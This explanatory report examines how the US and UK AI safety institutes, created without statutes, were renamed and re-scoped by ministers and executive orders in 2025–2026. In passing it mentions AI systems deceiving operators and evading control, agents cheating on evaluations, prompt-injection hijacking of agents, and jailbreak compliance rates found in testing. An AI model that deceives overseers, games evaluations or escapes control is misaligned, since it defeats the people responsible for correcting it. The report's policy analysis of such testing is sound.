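# Did the lack of a founding statute cause the US and UK AI safety institutes to change mission?

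## How the two institutes were created without statutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies the harm they could do. The United States and the United Kingdom each set one up in November 2023. Neither Congress nor Parliament passed an act to create them. The US institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency inside the Department of Commerce. The UK institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the British ministry in charge of AI policy. In 2025, after a change of government in both countries, the new leaders removed "safety" from both names and restated what the institutes were for. The US body was renamed again in autumn 2026.

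One explanation for these changes of mission is that both institutes were created by executive decision, so the next government could remake them the same way.

In *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024), the advocacy group Center for AI Policy made an early version of this argument. It warned that without legislation, the US institute's scope "could shift or even be eliminated through simple department-level action". The warning was about what the law allowed. It is harder to tell whether the lack of statutes explains what the governments later did, because they would also have needed a reason to change the institutes' missions.

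### The American order and the announcement

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies, and any later president can revoke it. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) is 36 pages long and covers subjects as varied as visas and robocalls, but only a few passages are relevant to the institute.

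In section 3(k) Biden defined a "dual-use foundation model" as, roughly, a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. His three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The last is close to what researchers call loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Testing and research on AI's capacity to cause mass harm in any of these ways are catastrophic-risk functions.

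Section 4.1 gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to write guidelines for safe AI development and for red-teaming, meaning structured attempts to find a model's flaws. It also required NIST to help provide testing environments and to launch an initiative on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, and it named cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples.

In Section 4.2, Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, and told Commerce to require reports from developers of dual-use models. The reports were to cover training plans, the protection of model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's output) and the results of the companies' own red-team tests. Until Commerce set its own threshold, developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or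 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

The order does not name the institute or direct NIST to create such a body. In the same order, Biden did establish a White House AI Council, and he told the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board and the Secretary of Health and Human Services to set up a task force.

President Donald Trump cancelled NIST's assignments when he revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (U.S. Code, notes). The revocation alone could not abolish the institute, because the order had not created it. But Trump had other means, and later that month he ordered officials to review every action that agencies had taken under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025).

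Two days after Biden signed the order, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) that it would set up the institute through NIST "at the direction of President Biden", to support the department's responsibilities under the order. The order therefore gave the institute its purpose and much of its early work, but the department decided to create it. A year later, in a review of its work under the order, the department listed the institute among what it had itself "established, staffed and stood up".

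In the summer of 2024 MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, wrongly reported that the institute had come into being "earlier this year" and that the executive order had established it. Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023) covered the announcement the week it was made, and a later MeriTalk article gave the year of creation as 2023. The confusion may come from NIST's notice naming Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director, which described the institute in one sentence as something that "will be established" and in another as already existing.

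### What NIST could already do

Commerce could act this quickly because Congress had already given NIST the powers that the institute would use. NIST's founding statute, the NIST Act, dates from 1901 and has been amended many times. The Future of Life Institute's *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)* lists the Act's provisions as the basic authority for the agency's work. Congress added a section on AI to the Act through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill.

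That section of the U.S. Code separates what NIST "shall" do from what its director "may" do. NIST must advance standards and frameworks for AI, support a framework for reducing risk, and support guidelines for trustworthy systems and for detecting bias. The director may support research on safety and robustness, auditing methods and benchmarks, and may sign contracts, including cooperative research arrangements with companies. A 2022 amendment added permission to build testbeds, including ones for examining how AI systems fail or are attacked. Under another provision of the U.S. Code's *Artificial intelligence*, the director is to continue this work and expand NIST's scientific staff for it.

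The section uses "may" for most of what the institute set out to do, so that work is permitted but not required. A director could stop testing whether models help people make bioweapons without breaching any duty in the section. The section does not mention weapons, and "control" appears only in a list of safety properties. The only kind of testing it requires concerns bias. NIST's existing powers could therefore support either an AI safety institute or a quite different one, which is the strongest legal point in favour of the claim that the lack of a founding statute caused the change of mission.

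### Authorization and appropriation

Statutory authorization is an act of the legislature that creates a body or programme, gives it duties and permits spending on it. An appropriation is a separate act that provides the money for a given year.

For fiscal year 2024, which ended on 30 September 2024, Congress had authorized $85.18 million for all of NIST's work under the AI section, but the authorization only permitted funding and did not provide it. In January 2024 four senators asked the appropriators for $10 million for the new institute, to pay for staff, testing environments and research partnerships, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). In March Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, announced that the institute would receive "up to $10 million", according to Kowatek's *As NIST funding challenges persist, Schumer announces $10 million*.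 Biden signed the money into law as part of a $460 billion spending package, Ripon Advance reported.

The institute therefore had an appropriation but no authorization of its own. The phrase "up to" set a maximum but no minimum. Authorized and appropriated amounts can move in opposite directions. The authorized sum for NIST's AI work rose by about 10 percent from 2023 to 2024, while the agency as a whole faced a budget cut, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, NIST seeing haircuts in FY2024 spending bill*. The Center for AI Policy described the $10 million as "authorized", which obscures the lack of authorization that the group wanted Congress to remedy.

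The AI section authorizes specific amounts only through fiscal year 2025, with $93.7 million for that year. NIST's duties under the section have no end date, and Congress can keep appropriating money for them.

### From taskforce to institute in Britain

The British institute began as a team inside government. In April 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary announced a taskforce on advanced AI, with an initial £100 million. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) calls it the Foundation Model Taskforce. By the autumn it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce. Sunak announced on 26 October that it would become an institute, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), which the technology secretary addressed to the chair of a House of Lords committee.

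The launch followed on 2 November, at the close of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The founding document is *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Donelan presented it to Parliament, which did not have to vote on it. One sentence in the paper turned the taskforce into the institute: "As of today, the Taskforce will become the AI Safety Institute". The research team became the core of the new body, and the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed on. Markson noted in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023) that the taskforce's other work, on finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capability, remained with the department.

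The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presented the institute's creation as putting the taskforce on a "permanent footing". This footing was a promise by ministers to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show a continuing need for it.

### How a minister creates a directorate

British ministers can do some things without an act of Parliament. Some of their powers come from statute and some from the royal prerogative (powers historically belonging to the monarch). Others come from the common law, because the Crown is a legal person that can hire people and sign contracts like anyone else. The classic statement of this position is a 1945 memorandum by Sir Granville Ram, then the government's chief legislative drafter. Ram was advising ministers on whether they needed legislation to move functions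 between departments after the war. He wrote that a statutory corporation has only the powers that statute confers, whereas a minister may use any power of the Crown that no statute has ruled out.

Officials later turned this advice into the "Ram doctrine", the idea that ministers can do anything a private person can do unless legislation forbids it. Baroness Scotland, a minister, defended the doctrine in Parliament (Hansard, 2003), giving everyday examples such as entering into contracts, employing staff and conveying property. Ten years later, the House of Lords Constitution Committee called the doctrine inaccurate in *The pre-emption of Parliament* and recommended that the government stop using the phrase, because judicial review, human rights law, the existing rights of private persons and rules on public money all limit what ministers may do.

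The courts have not made clear how far the government can act without a statute. In 2000 the Court of Appeal allowed the health secretary to keep a list of people unsuitable for work with children, although no statute provided for one, because a private person could have kept the same list. In 2008 the court felt bound by that decision and upheld a minister's early steps towards reorganising local government. But one of the judges, Lord Justice Carnwath, doubted the comparison with private persons and thought the Crown could act only for "identifiably 'governmental' purposes".

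An AI institute would probably pass either test. Private organisations already evaluate AI models with the developers' consent, and protecting the public from a dangerous technology is clearly a governmental purpose. The institute also does not need to be a separate legal person. The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, describes itself as a research organisation within the ministry. It is not an arm's-length body, which a ministry funds but ministers do not run day to day. This allowed Kyle, as technology secretary, to rename it by a written statement to Parliament in February 2025.

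The UK institute's funding does need Parliament's approval. Each year the government submits supply estimates, which set out what every department plans to spend. According to the government's estimates documents, Parliament normally approves them in July through a Supply and Appropriation Act, and until then departments run on an advance, usually 45 percent of the previous year's amounts. Because each estimate covers a department's whole annual spending, Parliament can fund the institute every year without a separate vote on it.

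The estimates alone are not supposed to be enough for a large, lasting service. Under a 1932 understanding between the Treasury and Parliament, most significant new policies that ministers intend to last need specific legislation before spending on delivery begins. HM Treasury's *DAO 02/26 letter* (2026) restates this rule, with exceptions for routine costs such as salaries, for initiatives of no more than two years and for spending of no more than £2.75 million a year. The institute inherited a £100 million programme and a promise of funding to 2030, so it exceeds both the time limit and the spending limit. The ministry may have treated the work as routine administration or relied on an existing statutory power to fund research; the founding paper does not identify the legal basis. Creating a directorate without a statute was ordinary British practice, but funding one on this scale for this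 long is harder to reconcile with the Treasury's rules.

### What the institutes were founded to do

The founding documents differ a good deal in how precisely they describe the institutes' work. The American functions in the table come from the Commerce Department's announcement, and the British ones come from the ministry's policy paper.

| Institute | Founding function | Catastrophic-risk function? |
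|---|---|---|
| US | Standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models | In part |
| US | Standards for authenticating AI-generated content | No |
| US | Testing environments for research on emerging risks and known impacts | In part |
| UK | Evaluating dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime, biology, chemistry and weapons acquisition | Yes |
| UK | Evaluating abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators or self-replication | Yes |
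| UK | Evaluating safeguards and the security of AI systems | In part |
| UK | Evaluating societal impacts, such as bias, privacy harms and effects on democracy | No |
| UK | Foundational safety research | In part |
| UK | Voluntary exchange of information among governments, companies, researchers and the public | No |

Commerce's announcement does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Those subjects came to the US institute through Biden's order. Section 4.1 named cybersecurity and biosecurity in NIST's assignments, but the order mentioned evasion of human control only in its definition of a dual-use model. Work on loss of control therefore had the weakest written basis of the US institute's catastrophic-risk functions from the start.

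Britain's 2023 paper gave the institute explicit functions on catastrophic risk but a broad mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". Ministers described the functions as initial, said the institute would adjust them as the field developed, and placed both safety and security in scope. This makes it harder to show mission drift, meaning that an organisation's work has moved away from the purpose its founders set. If the institute dropped its work on bias and did more on cyberattacks, it could still claim to be carrying out the 2023 paper.

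### Access by agreement

Neither institute could legally require a company to hand over a model, so both relied on voluntary agreements under which companies let them test their models. According to the British paper, leading AI companies had pledged priority access to the taskforce, and ministers would "seek" the same for the institute, whose evaluations "will depend on access to frontier AI systems". The institute was "not a regulator" and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

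In the United States, section 4.2 of the order required companies to send the government information, including the results of their own tests, but gave NIST no right to run tests itself. The US institute obtained access to models by signing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. That October, Biden issued a national security memorandum that made the institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing. The memorandum also told it to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, according to the Center for AI Policy. The president could set that target for his own agency, but the institute needed the companies' consent to meet it.

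Ministers created the British institute without legislation. In another answer in Hansard (2003), the government explained that ministers need no legislation to use powers that private individuals also have, but do need it to impose legal obligations. A minister can therefore ask a company for access to an unreleased model, as any private individual can, but cannot require it without legislation. An act of Parliament could have made access compulsory, or it could have established the institute in law and left access voluntary.

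## How the stated missions were rewritten in 2025 and 2026

Neither Congress nor Parliament voted on any of the three name changes. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, made the first in February 2025, and Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, made the second that June. The third followed an executive order that President Trump signed in September 2026. Kyle and Lutnick both restated their institutes' missions, whereas the 2026 change affected little beyond wording.

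### The US institute after Biden's order

On the day he returned to office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and dozens of Biden's other directives through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The revocation ended the companies' duty to report to the Commerce Department and removed the only American founding text that mentioned AI systems evading human control.

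The institute continued because that order had not created it. Three days later, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code, which ordered a review of agencies' earlier work. His advisers on science, AI and national security were to work with agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind any earlier work that conflicted with a new policy of American dominance in AI. The order also required an action plan within 180 days. Commerce therefore had to reconsider the institute, but Trump had not told it what to decide.

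The institute kept its old name for the next four months. It took no part in the AI summit in Paris that February, and Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described it as bracing for changes.

### Lutnick's statement of June 2025

The new name seems to have been undecided until the last week before the announcement. On 27 May Lutnick told an awards ceremony that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, and added, "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Two days later Axios reported that the administration planned to keep "safety" in the name. According to a source who had seen an early draft of the press release, the body would keep largely the same responsibilities, including international ones.

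On 3 June, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the institute's old name. Lutnick made the change through this press release, under Trump's direction. He did not need Congress because NIST's existing powers were broad enough for both the old and the new duties.

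Lutnick justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The charge is odd because the institute could not regulate anyone. The closest thing to a binding rule had been the reporting requirement in Biden's order, which Trump had cancelled in January. Lutnick also said that CAISI would keep commercial systems "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, found the language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick promised both to uphold national security standards and to free innovators from them.

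The duties that followed were more precise than the rhetoric. CAISI was to:

- develop guidelines for the security of AI systems and help industry to write voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security;
- compare American systems with those of adversaries, and track the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
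- look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden behaviour that a developer or attacker can trigger);
- coordinate evaluation with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and secure American dominance of international AI standards.

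### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered, on 23 July 2025. It is a list of recommended actions for agencies, so Congress did not have to approve it, and a later president can drop it.

The plan gave CAISI a large role for its size. It told CAISI to lead evaluations of frontier systems for national security risks, working with developers and with agencies with expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also told CAISI to examine foreign systems for backdoors and study whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's positions. The plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI.

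The plan called for a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), AI control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in collaboration with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The stated reason was that agencies cannot rely on unpredictable systems for defence or wherever lives are at stake. This research bears directly on loss of control, which complicates the view that the administration had abandoned research on controlling AI. However, CAISI was only a collaborator, and nobody added the subject to its mission.

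At the end of May 2026, NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organisations that contribute to its AI work. The National (2026) reported that the consortium would now focus on innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation, and that NIST said it made the change to carry out the action plan.

### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

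The third renaming began with Trump's campaign against the word "artificial". In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that the word made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" and that the order cites no other consultation.

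The White House (2026) published order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, on 29 September. In it, Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. By the next day, NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, was titled *Super intelligence*. By 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Replacing only "AI" with "SI" would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", but the new name also puts innovation before standards.

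Trump also had the Pentagon's AI office renamed the Super Intelligence Office, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. CAISSI's mission hardly changed with its name. On its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST lists the same six duties as Lutnick's 2025 statement, almost word for word, with "SI" for "AI". The other differences are small, such as a reference to NIST's staff where Lutnick had named its Information Technology Laboratory.

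The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains, however, that the order leaves the wording of existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged, and that "super intelligence" for now covers whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a statutory definition. Only Congress can enact one. If a statute had fixed the institute's name, Trump could have changed what officials called it in correspondence, but its legal name would have stayed the same until Congress amended the act.

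### Kyle's redefinition of the British institute

Kyle announced the British renaming at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, almost four months before Lutnick acted. He informed Parliament ten days later through a written statement and a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. A minister can report a decision in a written statement without asking for members' consent, so Kyle could announce the change abroad before telling Parliament.

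In the statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle presented the new name as a better description of what the team had always done. He wrote that its work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) presented the exclusion of these topics as a decision about the future. He wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech" and that the change would bring it into line with what the public expected.

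The letter's version fits the record better, because Kyle removed bias from a remit that had expressly included it since 2023. He could still have been right about the balance of the work, since researchers may have spent little time on bias. The government also continued to work on the subject. Kyle's department still funded responses to discrimination through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, and it kept a separate programme on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that AI products are trustworthy.

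Most of what Kyle kept concerned severe harm. He listed the use of AI to help with chemical and biological weapons and with cyberattacks. He added fraud and child sexual abuse, and set up a criminal misuse team to work on both with the Home Office. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the developer had released the weights. It was to work with the defence ministry's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and a newer laboratory for AI security research.

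Kyle also retained loss of control as a concern, though he didn't use that term. In both documents he cited the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. In the statement he added that the institute would be "critical" to dealing with future risks.

### The mission texts side by side

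The table compares the main functions in the founding documents with those in the texts that replaced them. For the US institute, the founding column covers Commerce's announcement and Biden's order.

| Function | US, 2023 | US, June 2025 | US, autumn 2026 | UK, 2023 | UK, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | In the order only | Named | Named | Named | Named |
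| Cyberattacks | In the order only | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | In the order's definition only | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Weapons in general | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | In the order's definition only | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Named | As risks "from the models themselves" |
| Bias and other societal harms | As "known impacts" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Named | Bias excluded |
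| Authenticating AI-generated content | Named | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Cybercrime only | Named |
| Assessing foreign systems | Not mentioned | Named | Named | Not mentioned | Models from any country |
| Opposing foreign regulation | Not mentioned | Named | Named | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

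Lutnick's text was clearer than the 2023 announcement about biological, chemical and cyber risks. It included tests for these risks in the institute's description of its purpose after Biden's order, the original basis for the tests, had been revoked. His list omits nuclear and radiological weapons, but this matters less than it may seem, because CAISI's evaluations were to be unclassified and the Department of Energy, with which it was to coordinate, runs the national laboratories that handle nuclear secrets.

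The omission of loss of control is harder to excuse. Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave the list open, so a director could add loss of control without contradicting the text, but the word "demonstrable" makes that harder to justify. A tester can show that a model answers a question about a toxin, but it is much harder to show in a laboratory that a future system would resist its operators, and sceptics have long called that risk speculative. Lutnick did ask CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior", which calls for some of the same techniques, but only in adversaries' systems, where the worry is that a foreign developer has planted something. That duty would not cover an American model that deceived its own operators.

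The international role changed most. In May 2024, as an AI summit opened in Seoul, Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, announced plans for a global network of AI safety institutes, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. Lutnick gave CAISI the job of protecting American companies from other countries' rules. The network still exists, but like CAISI it dropped "safety" from its name, and it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. According to NIST, it has since published a list of evaluation practices.

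### What the US institute evaluated

CAISI's early results covered both its older security work and its new interest in foreign competition. In July 2025 it tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI later reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could take over the systems the agent had access to in that session, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI got access to the product through a voluntary agreement like those its predecessor signed in 2024.

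CAISI published its first major comparison on 30 September 2025. It tested three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had inserted into their task. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

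Testing whether a model complies with malicious requests is safety work by any definition, including that of the institute's founders. Counting party narratives is closer to evaluating political bias, which Lutnick had left out of the mission except where a foreign adversary was involved. Lutnick used the report to warn Americans against relying on foreign AI, so it served as both a security test and an argument in a commercial rivalry.

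CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, and later evaluated GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI can test them without the developer's agreement. A company that lets CAISI test a closed model before release, by contrast, may expect some say over what becomes public. Chinese models may therefore be prominent in the published reports because they are easier to access, as well as because of the new mission.

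Some other work doesn't fit clearly under either label. CAISI agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to help evaluate AI during federal procurement. It also worked with the British institute, and its research blog discussed how AI agents cheat on evaluations. Such cheating matters to people worried about loss of control because it makes a model's other test results less reliable.

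Publication of model assessments stopped in 2026, but guidance continued to appear under the CAISSI name. One document covers readiness for incidents during model training and evaluation. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asked for comments on draft guidance by 22 February 2027. "Uplift" is how much access to a model changes what a person can do. Researchers commonly measure it by giving one group the model and another only ordinary tools such as web search, then comparing how well each group does. The method can measure office productivity, but it is also the usual test of whether AI helps a novice make a weapon, the first danger listed in Biden's order.

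### Drift or narrowing

People who call this mission drift have more evidence than the missing word. The founders asked the institute to study harm, and Lutnick also asked it to help American companies win. The two jobs can conflict. If the institute finds a serious flaw in a leading American model, a foreign regulator could use that evidence, yet the institute now has a duty to argue against foreign regulation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) presented the change as a sign that the administration put innovation first, although the body would continue to evaluate safety. Carvao saw a shift of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation".

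Events in 2026 strengthened this case. In September, after reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Loss of control had become a public concern, but the mission text issued that autumn under the CAISSI name still did not mention it.

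Others thought Lutnick had preserved what mattered. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He pointed to CAISI's focus on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation and the risks of both domestic and foreign models. In the same statement he urged lawmakers to give CAISI enough money and authority, so he had a reason to stress continuity. Still, the texts support him on biological, chemical and cyber risks. A small institute that stops working on content labels and bias can spend more time on dangers that could kill many people, and NIST as a whole still had its statutory duty to support guidelines on bias.

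The administration also resumed some of the work it had dropped. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told several agencies, including NIST, to develop a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models. The Congressional Research Service noted that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the order he had revoked. This suggests that the government was not moving steadily away from frontier risk.

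"Narrowing" describes the British change well, but only part of the American one. Kyle dropped bias, kept the severe risks, including loss of control, and added crimes that a broad founding mission could easily accommodate. Lutnick's text narrowed the work on harm but widened the mission as a whole by adding competition with China and advocacy against foreign rules. Those additions meet the definition of mission drift even if every biological and cyber test continued as before. The written American change on loss of control was smaller, because the subject had only ever appeared in an order's definition. Neither institute had a statute, so Kyle was as free as Lutnick to leave loss of control out. He chose to keep it, so the two ministers' aims must account for the difference.

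## Control through directors, publication and money in the United States

A government can redirect an institute without rewriting its mission statement. It can change the director, keep the findings private, make the important decisions elsewhere, or leave the budget too small for the work. The Trump administration did the first three to the US institute in 2026, while the mission statement Lutnick issued in 2025 stayed almost the same. Congress had most of the control over the budget.

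### The directors

No statute creates the post of director, so none sets a term of office or limits the reasons for dismissal. The commerce secretary can appoint or dismiss the director, and the White House can tell the secretary to do either.

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office. That month journalists reported that NIST planned to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, most of them recent hires. This alarmed the institute's supporters, because it was little more than a year old and had many recent hires. The figure covered all of NIST, and it doesn't show how many of the institute's own staff left.

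Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as director on Monday 20 April 2026 and was out by Thursday. A Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said that the department had decided to go in a different direction, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. In this account, the department chose Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. But anonymous sources told the Washington Post that the White House forced Burns out because officials were concerned that he had worked for Anthropic, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, also citing the Post, adds that the White House acted once it realised where he had worked.

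The Post's version explains the timing better. A department that simply preferred another candidate would normally have decided before the first one started work. The administration was also in open conflict with Anthropic. Earlier in the year it had designated the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts. If the Post is right, the removal made the job harder to fill, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so at a company that builds them.

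Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term, left after three months. Commerce confirmed his resignation on 20 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and a department official said the appointment had always been meant to be temporary. The April accounts of his selection did not describe it as temporary. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote in the same letter that Fall had resigned and that the White House had reportedly ousted him. The other accounts describe only a resignation. In October, Fall became a vice president at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, according to CSIS (2026).

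Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting director three weeks after becoming director of NIST. Commerce told Axios in July that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by 8 November, when ABC News carried an Associated Press story on the institute. During those months, Raman ran both NIST and the institute while several more powerful officials competed over AI policy.

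### The halt to publication

On 5 May 2026, less than two weeks after Burns left, Commerce announced new agreements for the institute to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. Later that month the department removed the section describing these agreements from its website without explanation, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer that argues for a stronger institute. Outsiders could no longer read the department's own account of what the companies had agreed to. The removal didn't end the agreements, and two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that summer that it was still testing frontier models.

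The instruction to stop publishing came in June, after Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order gave much of the sensitive testing to other agencies. It told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Under the order's voluntary framework, companies could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release, down from a reported 90 days in an earlier draft.

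A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story. He works in the White House, outside the Commerce Department's chain of command. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

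There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because attackers could use a detailed report on a model's hacking ability to choose a model and perhaps to learn how to use it. That argument is weaker for summaries that leave out the methods, and weaker still for models that anyone can download and test.

The first known objection from Congress came from a Republican, Senator Ted Budd. On 26 June he wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI continue its mission and to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's part in testing and proposed that it and CAISI work together. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

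Khanna wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask why the White House had removed the directors, why the page on the testing agreements had disappeared and why officials had blocked the assessment reports. He wanted answers by 1 September, but as a member of the minority party he could not compel them.

### What the institute still published

The halt was not complete. On 23 July, six weeks after the Journal's story, NIST published a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a test in which a model is given a software vulnerability and must build a working attack from it. The testers also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive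 cyber operations. CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 must also have come after the halt, because Z.ai released that model only in mid-June.

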